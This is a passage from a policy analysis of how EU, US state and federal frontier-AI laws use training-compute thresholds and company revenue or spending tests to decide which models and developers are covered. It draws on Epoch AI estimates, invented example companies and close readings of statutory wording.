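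The outside audits that Illinois requires could help, since the engrossed text of SB 315 gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company that calculates a total of 9.9 × 10^25 and concludes that the law doesn't apply to it has no auditor to check the calculation. The audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation.

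New York may be able to address this without new legislation. Gluck points out in an updated comparison that the amended RAISE Act gives regulators direct rulemaking authority, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature. New York's Department of Financial Services could use that authority to publish a standard counting method, though it couldn't change the 10^26 threshold in the statute.

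Even with a standard method, someone would need to check developers' estimates. A law could require any developer whose estimate exceeds half the threshold to keep its calculation, along with records of chips, running time, parameters and tokens, and to show them to the regulator on request. The regulator should also be able to request billing records from the company that supplied the chips, since the developer has the most to gain from a low estimate.

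## Testing which models a threshold catches

Even an accurate compute total shows only whether a model is above or below a threshold, not whether it is a model the law is meant to regulate. Like a medical screening test, a threshold can flag models it shouldn't and miss ones it should catch. A drafter can check for these errors by listing real models, estimating how much compute each one used, and comparing those estimates with what the models can do.

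### How many models are above each line

The most detailed public count comes from the research institute Epoch AI. It lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU threshold, and another 22 that it believes fell short but can't rule out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. The list stops at models from mid-2025.

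Epoch looked for candidates among releases from companies with enough chips for such large training runs, top scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It calculated a model's compute from its parameters and training data, or from the chips and training time, when it had those details. Otherwise, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating score to compute for models with known compute, then found the compute that matched the new model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks.

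Epoch tested this second method on models whose true totals it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true total was 7.9 × 10^24, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, so with an average-sized error its true total could be above the American threshold. For eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no number and infers from their quality and their developers' resources that they passed 10^25. It attributes only one total, for Inflection-2, to a figure the developer reported directly.

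The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, 12 used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, so tripling the EU threshold would have excluded about half of them. Six used at least 5 × 10^25, and two used at least 10^26.

#### The projections

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models would appear each year and estimated their training compute relative to the largest run, using the pattern since 2010, in which a few models come close to the largest and most are far smaller.

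Those figures are for the median scenario, in which the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off at about $30 billion for the largest cluster of chips, but the count still rises from zero in 2023 to about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and the count reaches about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

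A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) by Kumar and Manning, gives a 90% range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Epoch expects somewhat faster growth, since its median for models above 10^26 is already 80 at the start of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Kumar and Manning mainly use Epoch's data.

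It is hard to tell whether the projections are coming true. Epoch AI expected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, but it has identified only three in its published estimates: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch puts at about 5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch still described Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the largest known training run.

One possible explanation is that developers have trained fewer giant models than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have used a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods. The other is that developers have trained such models and kept the totals secret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At the illustrative price of $2 per 10^18 operations,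 a run of 10^26 costs $200 million, so that budget would pay for about 50. Much of the money presumably goes on serving customers, but the leading companies can easily afford a training run that passes the threshold. The projection of 30 may well be right, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

The projections may also understate a regulator's paperwork, because Epoch counts training runs rather than releases. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but the American laws may require a developer to publish a new report for each such version. The projections also leave out models that companies never reveal, some of which the laws would cover from the start of training.

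### How the thresholds sort recent models

To see whether a threshold catches the right models, a drafter needs a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark. In simplified form, a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d))),

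where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. If d is 150 and s is 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%. The fit estimates all three quantities together, so a good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's ECI more than a good result on an easy one.

The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates from mid-2026 with ECI scores it published in August. Epoch changed the index's method in November. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

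| Model and release date | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Closed | Unknown | 162.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Closed | Unknown | 161.7 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | Unknown | 157.3 | Probably | Very probably not |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Closed | Unknown | 154.6 | Unknown | Unknown |
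| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 | Just below | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 146.9 | Yes | Yes |

The four models with compute estimates score within about three points of each other, but the EU threshold catches GPT-5 and Grok 4 and misses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. The American threshold catches only Grok 4, which has the lowest score of the eight models. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

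Some of that contrast may not be real. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores are close enough that the true order could be different. Epoch also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would inflate the scores of the two Chinese models. Those models also came out six to nine months after Grok 4, so they benefited from newer methods. But even if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 were five times the true value, Grok 4 would still have used ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

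Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU threshold, a gap of 3 × 10^23 operations. The Commission's guidelines require providers to count the operations used to generate private training data, which could easily close that gap. The estimate is precise enough to place the model near the threshold, but not to establish whether it is above or below.

#### Working out an undisclosed total

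Partial information is enough to make a good guess about whether Kimi K3 reaches 10^25 operations. Its developer, Moonshot, disclosed more about an earlier model, K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). That makes 3.0 × 10^24 operations, before the later stages of training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives K3's figure as 104.2 billion parameters per token, so K3 would reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 trained on.

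K3 probably trained on far more than that. If Kimi K2.5 has as many active parameters as K2, Epoch's estimate of its training compute implies about 30 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same amount of data would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 operations. K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

K3 is therefore probably in the EU's upper tier and outside the state laws, although it scored higher than every model in Epoch's index that was released before March 2026. A second index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), put K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights that month, so a state that wanted to regulate K3 would be dealing with a model anyone could download.

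#### What the unknowns mean for enforcement

The table has no compute figure for any of its four highest-scoring models. Outsiders can best estimate compute for open-weight models whose developers publish technical reports, and those models tend to be smaller. The models most likely to be above 10^26 come from the developers that disclose least.

This makes it hard for the public to notice a breach of the state laws. A company that publishes the transparency report required for a frontier model effectively concedes that the model passed the threshold. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law. A high ECI score doesn't settle the question, because Kimi K3 scored well with much less compute. A state attorney general would need the developer's records to find out.

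The EU is better placed to deal with secrecy because the Commission's new enforcement powers let it demand information and documents from providers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. This includes a total that the public can't see. The Commission still needs some reason to ask, and benchmark scores can help provide one. If a model performs like its covered competitors but its provider hasn't notified the Commission, that provider is an obvious candidate for a request for information.

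### Why compute and capability come apart

More compute produces better models when other things stay the same. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes in July 2024. The version with 8 billion parameters has an ECI of 115.4, the 70 billion version has 125.5, and the 405 billion version has 129.0. A fifty-fold increase in size therefore brought a gain of 13.6 points. Compute can also predict capability fairly well among models from the same period, which is why Epoch can estimate one from the other.

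But the highest ECI score has also risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A year of general progress has raised scores roughly as much as making Llama fifty times larger. A threshold that separates strong models from weak ones in one year therefore can't be expected to do so three years later.

#### Better training methods

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Epoch cites a range in which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The free-market think tank Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

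Three years after the executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer could match the performance that this much compute would originally have bought with:

- 2.1 × 10^25 operations, if efficiency doubles every 16 months
- 1.7 × 10^25, if it improves 1.8 times a year
- 6.7 × 10^23, if it improves 5.3 times a year

Even at the slowest rate, almost four-fifths of the original compute is no longer necessary. At the fastest rate, the equivalent threshold would be 1/150 of the one in the state laws. This uncertainty is a problem for drafters, who can be confident that a fixed threshold will become too high for a given level of danger but can't predict how soon.

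Individual models show similar gains. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which it released a year earlier. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, and the model has an ECI of 140.7. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, used about 13 times as much compute and scores 137.6. The margins of error overlap, so the smaller model may only have matched the larger one. Gpt-oss-120b also reasons before it answers, which GPT-4.5 doesn't, so the gain didn't come only from more efficient training.

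#### Borrowing from a larger model

A developer can also produce a capable model without a large training run by starting from one that is already capable. Maldonado lists four methods in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026): distillation, quantization (storing each parameter with fewer bits), pruning (deleting parameters that matter little) and sparse upcycling (turning a dense model into a mixture of experts). Maldonado says all four yield smaller models at a fraction of the cost. However, sparse upcycling usually makes a model larger.

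Quantization and pruning start from the original weights, so a rule on cumulative compute can count the original model's total toward the new model. The American rules don't clearly do this for distillation, so of the four methods, distillation leaves the most serious gap in a compute threshold.

The comparisons above show that small models can catch up with large ones, but it is hard to measure how much distillation contributes to the scores in the table. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs has good reason not to announce it, and the same model usually benefits from better data and methods too.

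#### Computing at the time of use

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute on each question. Epoch finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year among these models and by 6 points a year among other models. Companies have also put most of their effort into reasoning models, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because R1 started from V3's weights. V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. This gain of 6.6 points is almost half of what Llama gained from a fifty-fold increase in size. Some of it came from the extra training that taught R1 to reason. A cumulative total of training compute would include that training, but not the compute R1 uses to write long answers for its users.

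OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. The Pro version of GPT-5 scores only 0.3 points higher than the standard one, but the difference is 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each difference is within the margin of error, but the Pro version scores higher every time. A customer who pays for more computing may therefore get a noticeably more capable model, while the model's legal status stays the same under all of the frontier laws.

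### The dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers were arguing about compute thresholds before any of the state laws existed. In 2024 Sara Hooker opposed them, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them the same year, but only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with developers' obligations based on other evidence.

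The evidence since then supports much of Hooker's criticism. It also counts against how the states have used Heim and Koessler's idea, though it doesn't refute the idea itself. In a two-stage test, the first stage should be broad, because the second stage can exempt a harmless model but can't catch a dangerous one that the first stage missed. A threshold of 10^26 is a poor first stage because it misses three of the four models in the table with compute estimates, and probably Kimi K3. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would catch all five. The state laws also have no second stage.

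The EU's design has a lower threshold, a rebuttable presumption and individual designation, which makes it closer to what Heim and Koessler proposed. Even so, Kimi K2.5 falls below its threshold.

Later critics have focused on the threshold being fixed. Maldonado argues that there is "no strong technical basis" for the existing definitions. Maldonado also argues that the category will grow from a handful of models to a couple of hundred, which was never intended, and that efficient training, distillation and reasoning let capable models escape it.

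Both complaints are fair, but they call for opposite corrections. A higher threshold would keep the category small but miss more capable models, while a lower one would catch those models along with many harmless ones. No single number can fix both problems, so drafters have to decide which one the law should address. If the law is aimed at models whose dangers nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set relative to the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. If the law is aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, although the list of covered models would then grow even faster.

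Maldonado proposes dropping the fixed compute threshold. Congress would instead direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in these laws, and to update it regularly. This would treat Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 alike if they were equally dangerous, which no compute threshold can do. But like other capability tests, it would be expensive and produce results late. Maldonado also wants to keep the category to a relatively small number of models. This is hard to reconcile with a capability test, because if 200 models can help someone build a weapon, an accurate test will identify all of them.

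A general index such as the ECI can't serve as that test. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field, so a model that excelled only at designing toxins could have a low ECI score. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, partly based on benchmarks that the general one leaves out. A legal test would need something similar for each kind of harm.

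Reason Foundation makes the best case for keeping the American threshold for now. It supports SB 53 because the law covers few companies and mainly requires disclosure, which will give legislators the information they need to write better rules. But it also expects that a fixed threshold will eventually miss new models that are just as powerful as the older, inefficient ones it still catches. Kimi K2.5 is already a fairly good example of the former, and Grok 4 of the latter.

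### What each kind of error costs

A threshold that is too broad makes developers of harmless models pay for reports, audits and legal advice. It also leaves the regulator less time for each report. Suppose a regulator has five analysts who each work 48 weeks a year and need three weeks to read a frontier developer's report properly. Together they can read 80 reports a year. In Epoch's median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 grows by more than 60 a year between 2028 and 2030, and if developers release three versions of each, the regulator will receive at least 180 reports a year. It would then have to skim, and might spend no more time on the one report that mattered than on the rest. Reason Foundation has a similar worry about SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed.

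A threshold that is too narrow exempts dangerous models from the law's duties. It can also encourage developers to create such models because, as Lenhart and colleagues point out, a developer may work on getting under the threshold instead of making the model safer. They also ask whether a rule that addresses most of the foreseeable risks is good enough, given the added cost of addressing the rest. It often is for ordinary consumer harms, but in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, the few models that the rule misses could account for most of the danger.

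The two errors can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose that widening a definition brings in one dangerous model along with *n* harmless ones. The wider definition is worthwhile if

p × H × r > (n + 1) × c,

where *p* is the chance that the dangerous model causes a disaster, *H* is the cost of the disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the duty removes, and *c* is the cost of compliance for each model. If *p* is 1% and *H* is $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million. A duty that removes 1% of the risk and costs $5,000 per model is worth extending to as many as 18 harmless models for each dangerous one. A duty that removes 20% of the risk but costs $1 million is worth extending to none at all unless the definition is accurate enough to bring in fewer than one harmless model per dangerous one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true values, but they show why the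 right breadth depends on the duty.

SB 53's duties differ a great deal in this respect. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), sets them out:

**Whistleblower protection.** The law bars developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks. Covering a harmless model places almost no burden on its developer, who has few such reports to suppress. Missing a dangerous model is a much more serious error, because the developer's staff may be the only people who know that a model below the threshold is dangerous. This protection should therefore have the broadest definition of all, and could reasonably do without a compute threshold.

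**Incident reports.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer whose model never causes an incident has nothing to report, but still needs a way to detect incidents. Covering too few models is again a worse error than covering too many, particularly because a serious incident involving a smaller model would be good evidence that the threshold is too high.

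A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys each frontier model, so the work recurs with every release. Covering a model unnecessarily and missing one that should be covered are more evenly balanced errors for this requirement. A threshold near 10^25 FLOP seems defensible if the report is short, but not if each one needs weeks of legal review.

**Safety frameworks.** Developers need specialist staff to write, publish and annually review a framework, and the outside audits that Illinois also requires add to the cost. Over-inclusion does the most damage with this requirement, because it burdens developers that have no serious risks to manage and takes up the time of the few people qualified to do the work. A narrow definition is appropriate, as long as the regulator can add a model that turns out to be dangerous.

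The FRONTIER Act would give the government the power to halt a model. Although this is the most drastic measure, it needs a broad definition of the models it covers. Covering a harmless model has no effect unless the government can also show an imminent catastrophic risk. But if the definition excludes a dangerous model, the government would have to wait for a new law while the danger was already imminent. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations could exclude a model like Kimi K3.

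## Deciding which developers are covered

Compute thresholds apply to models, but the law's duties fall on companies. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations could come from a firm with hundreds of lawyers or a laboratory with forty staff. Most US frontier laws therefore add a test of the company. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but only those who also meet the company test have the expensive duties. SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly is an exception, since it treats anyone who has trained a frontier model as a developer, whatever their size.

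### What the company test changes

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For a developer that isn't "large", the text in AGORA requires only seven items, none of them about danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments to the report, follow a published safety framework, and tell the state about catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

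The test also determines who can be fined. Under SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but these provisions set no penalty for it. Employees of smaller frontier developers have whistleblower protection in California and Illinois, but not under the RAISE Act.

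California narrowed its company test late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. To address opponents' concerns, the legislature raised the threshold to $500 million, removed that power and gave smaller frontier developers the lighter report.

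The federal FRONTIER Act would require more of small developers. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, even the lowest tier would have to report on a model's capabilities and risk assessments. The summary mentions no minimum developer size for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Revenue, computing cost and research spending

California, Illinois and New York call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is easy to check because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. It indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but not how close the company is to the frontier. The laws count revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in grocery sales would count as large if it trained one frontier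 model.

The original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. It would have placed a much heavier duty on them, barring them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). According to the law firm Jones Walker, the change to a revenue test came from Governor Hochul's negotiations to align New York with California.

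Michigan's bill does without a compute threshold. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a "large developer" as a person that has developed:

- a foundation model whose computing cost at least $5 million, and
- within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models whose computing cost at least $100 million in total.

The House Judiciary Committee reported the bill to the full House in September 2025 (Michigan Legislature, *Journal of the House*, 2025). The bill's $5 million condition excludes almost no developer that meets the $100 million condition, because a developer would have to produce at least 21 models in a year to reach $100 million without any model costing $5 million. The $100 million condition matters more because it combines the costs of a developer's models. A developer could therefore be covered even if every model stayed below 10^26 operations.

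The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures". A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in those expenditures. It must also pay a licensed outside body for continuing assessment. The lower tier's thresholds average only about $17 million a year in revenue but $333 million a year in spending.

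The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines those expenditures to include spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It doesn't mention the cost of running a model for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two, and the bill gives no method for doing so. Spending counts whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. The definition also covers AI of any kind, so a frontier developer's spending on self-driving cars would count.

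### Four companies under each test

The largest AI companies meet every test. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If only an eighth of that went on development, the company met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion condition in those three months. The tests give different results for less typical companies, such as these invented ones. Each trained its models within the past year and has no affiliates. The costs assume the same $2 per 10^18 operations as before.

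| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Models trained | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | $20 billion | $800 million | One, 1.5 × 10^26 operations | $300 million |
| Laboratory | $10 million | $4 billion | One, 4 × 10^26 | $800 million |
| Foreign open-weight developer | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Three, 2 × 10^25 each | $120 million |
| Private university in New York | $8 billion | $150 million | One, 1.2 × 10^26, on donated chips | $240 million |

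The laws would classify them as follows:

| Company | SB 53 and SB 315 | Amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act | HB 4668 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Large | Large | Covered | Covered | Lowest tier |
| Laboratory | Not large | Not large | Covered | Covered | Lowest tier |
| Foreign developer | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| University | Large | Exempt for research | Exempt for research | Covered | Lowest tier |

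The laboratory is the most troubling case. It has used more computing than the other three combined, but current state laws require it to publish little more than a page listing its model's languages and intended uses. It has spent four times the amount required for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, but it falls outside that tier because its three-year revenue of $30 million is below the $50 million minimum. A company that has spent $4 billion can afford an auditor, so it doesn't need the protection that a revenue floor presumably gives young companies. A lack of sales also doesn't make a laboratory safer, because it may be using its best model internally, where no customer will notice a fault.

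The cloud firm, by contrast, counts as large in all three states because of its revenue, even though AI is a sideline. But the FRONTIER Act leaves it in the lowest tier because its spending is $200 million too low for a higher one. If it hosted other companies' models and trained none of its own, it would not be a frontier developer under any of these laws, whatever its revenue.

Only Michigan's bill covers the foreign developer, since none of its models comes near 10^26 operations. Real developers of this kind could fall outside Michigan's test too. Moonshot's two 2026 models, for example, would have cost about $50 million together, half of what the bill requires, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and the rough calculation above for Kimi K3.

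Whether the university is covered depends on how a law treats gifts. Michigan values computing at US cloud prices, so donated chips count in full. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so donated chips probably don't count. California and Illinois use only revenue, which for a university could include tuition and hospital fees.

None of the four is "large" under the FRONTIER Act. Replacing "and" with "or" between its two conditions would make the cloud firm, the laboratory and the university large. With a revenue floor of only $50 million over three years, though, it would also add many modest businesses that had trained a single frontier model. A drafter who wants to cover both rich companies and heavy spenders could use higher figures:

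> "Large frontier developer" means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, during any 12 consecutive months of the preceding 36, had gross revenues above $500 million or spent more than $500 million on AI development. Donated computing counts as spending at its market price.

The first annual review of SB 53's definitions, due by 1 January 2027, gives California a good opportunity to consider something similar. The review must consider whether to update "large frontier developer" so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. The laboratory is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, but the current definition does not cover it.

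### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law may not need a test based on models if a test based on companies can identify the right developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that the main trigger should be a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending brings in a new company before its first year of heavy spending is over.

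The case for covering developers based on the company rather than the model rests partly on the weakness of compute thresholds. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly too small to meet SB 1047's threshold. A definition based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid that problem but would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can follow them more easily.

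They also argue that some dangers don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method more valuable than the weights, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its internal systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that does. US law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, focuses on the product, and a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

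A company trigger also makes it less important to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because a law can require regular reports on everything the company is developing. Under Michigan's bill, a large developer would have to produce a report every 90 days. For each kind of critical risk that had changed, it would have to assess whichever of its models posed the greatest danger, including unreleased ones. The developer couldn't avoid the report by calling a new model an update.

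The sample statute also has a boundary problem, because it counts spending only on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and to match or surpass typical human reasoning. A company with a $3 billion AI budget would have to separate that work from its research on, say, advertising, and would have an incentive to assign shared costs to the research that doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition leaves less room for this but also counts irrelevant spending.

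A more serious objection is that a small company can hold a dangerous model. Of the four invented companies, probably only the laboratory would meet the $1 billion trigger, since its spending averages $1.3 billion a year. The foreign developer averages $500 million and would have no duties, even if its models could help someone make a weapon. Kimi K2.5 suggests that a capable model can cost little. It scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and its estimated training compute would cost about $12 million at the illustrative price. Its developer's whole research budget was surely much larger, but could still be well below $1 billion.

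Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they suggest a separate company-based regime if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think restricting who may possess powerful models might be necessary, but say it would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, and they admit they have no very good answer.

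That reply defends company-based rules as one part of a system, which is all the paper claims for them, but it doesn't justify making company size a condition of every duty. A company test fits duties about security, staff and governance well, because the company has to change to meet them. A power to stop a particular model should depend on that model, whoever owns it. The paper considers a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, and calls it a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are already close to this hybrid, though most of their duties still concern frontier models specifically.

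### The words that decide hard cases

#### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act cover a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so the status is permanent, even for a company that later gives up AI. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of". A company that finished its only frontier model before the law takes effect in January 2027 could argue that it no longer trains one and so isn't covered. A court would probably reject this, since the law is plainly meant to cover models in use, but the wording "has trained" would avoid the dispute. Michigan's "has developed" leaves out a company still training its first large model.

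A company that buys a finished frontier model hasn't trained it, so it may not count as a frontier developer. If the seller then closes down, there may be nobody left with legal duties for a model that millions of people use. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but only large frontier developers have to file one, so the buyer may not have to. A law could close this gap by treating anyone who acquires control of a frontier model's weights from its developer as the developer, except people who merely download a public copy.

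Illinois considered and dropped a rule for modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have excluded a model's original trainer from the definition of frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The sponsor presumably didn't want developers to be responsible for other people's changes. But read literally, the clause would have exempted the original developer from the whole law once an unaffiliated person fine-tuned its model. Adding "with respect to that version" would have limited the exemption to the modified model.

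#### "Person" and the academic exception

In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to exclude government laboratories and probably state universities. SB 53 doesn't define the word, so a court might have to decide whether the University of California is a person. The question could arise because SB 53 also plans a public computing cluster, to be located at that university if possible.

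New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. On a literal reading, Columbia is exempt and Stanford is not, even if they train a model together. Gluck notes that SB 53 has no such exception. Neither does Illinois's SB 315, but its definition of "deploy" excludes any release made primarily for research. A university in Illinois could therefore share a frontier model with other researchers without publishing a transparency report, although it would still need a safety framework if it had enough revenue to count as a large developer.

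The exemption has little effect for now because few universities could afford to train a frontier model. It could matter if a university licensed its model to a start-up. The university might lose the exemption for that activity, since licensing is hardly academic research, but the start-up would have no duties because it didn't train the model. Drafters should state what happens when an exempt model enters commercial use.

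#### "Affiliate"

The three state laws count the revenue of any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. If the laboratory's founder also controlled a shipping company with $600 million in revenue, the two companies would be under common control and the laboratory would count as large. A cloud company with a 30% stake is a harder case, especially if it also appoints directors and supplies all the laboratory's chips. None of the three laws defines "control", so whether the cloud company controls the laboratory would depend on how a court read the word.

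The FRONTIER Act also adds affiliates' figures together, though its definition of an affiliate seems to require an intermediary between the two companies. Michigan's bill doesn't mention affiliates, so a parent company could put $60 million of training in each of two subsidiaries and neither would reach the $100 million threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that restructuring to evade the law would be obvious. That is probably true of the leading companies, but a one-sentence affiliate clause would avoid a lawsuit over whether to treat related companies as one.

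#### The period measured

If the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company knows in January whether it will count as large that year. The disadvantage is delay, which matters in an industry where revenue can multiply in a year. A developer with $200 million in revenue in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not count as large under the state laws until January 2028.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month. The same developer would become large once its cumulative revenue and spending both passed the thresholds, and would then normally have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The 36-month window keeps a company in the tier for some time after it cuts its spending.

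Michigan's 12-month window creates gaps in coverage. A laboratory that finished one $800 million model every 18 months would be covered for a year after each one and then uncovered for six months, while its customers kept using the model. The wording also leaves unclear whether the computing must fall within the 12 months or only the model's completion.

#### Territorial reach

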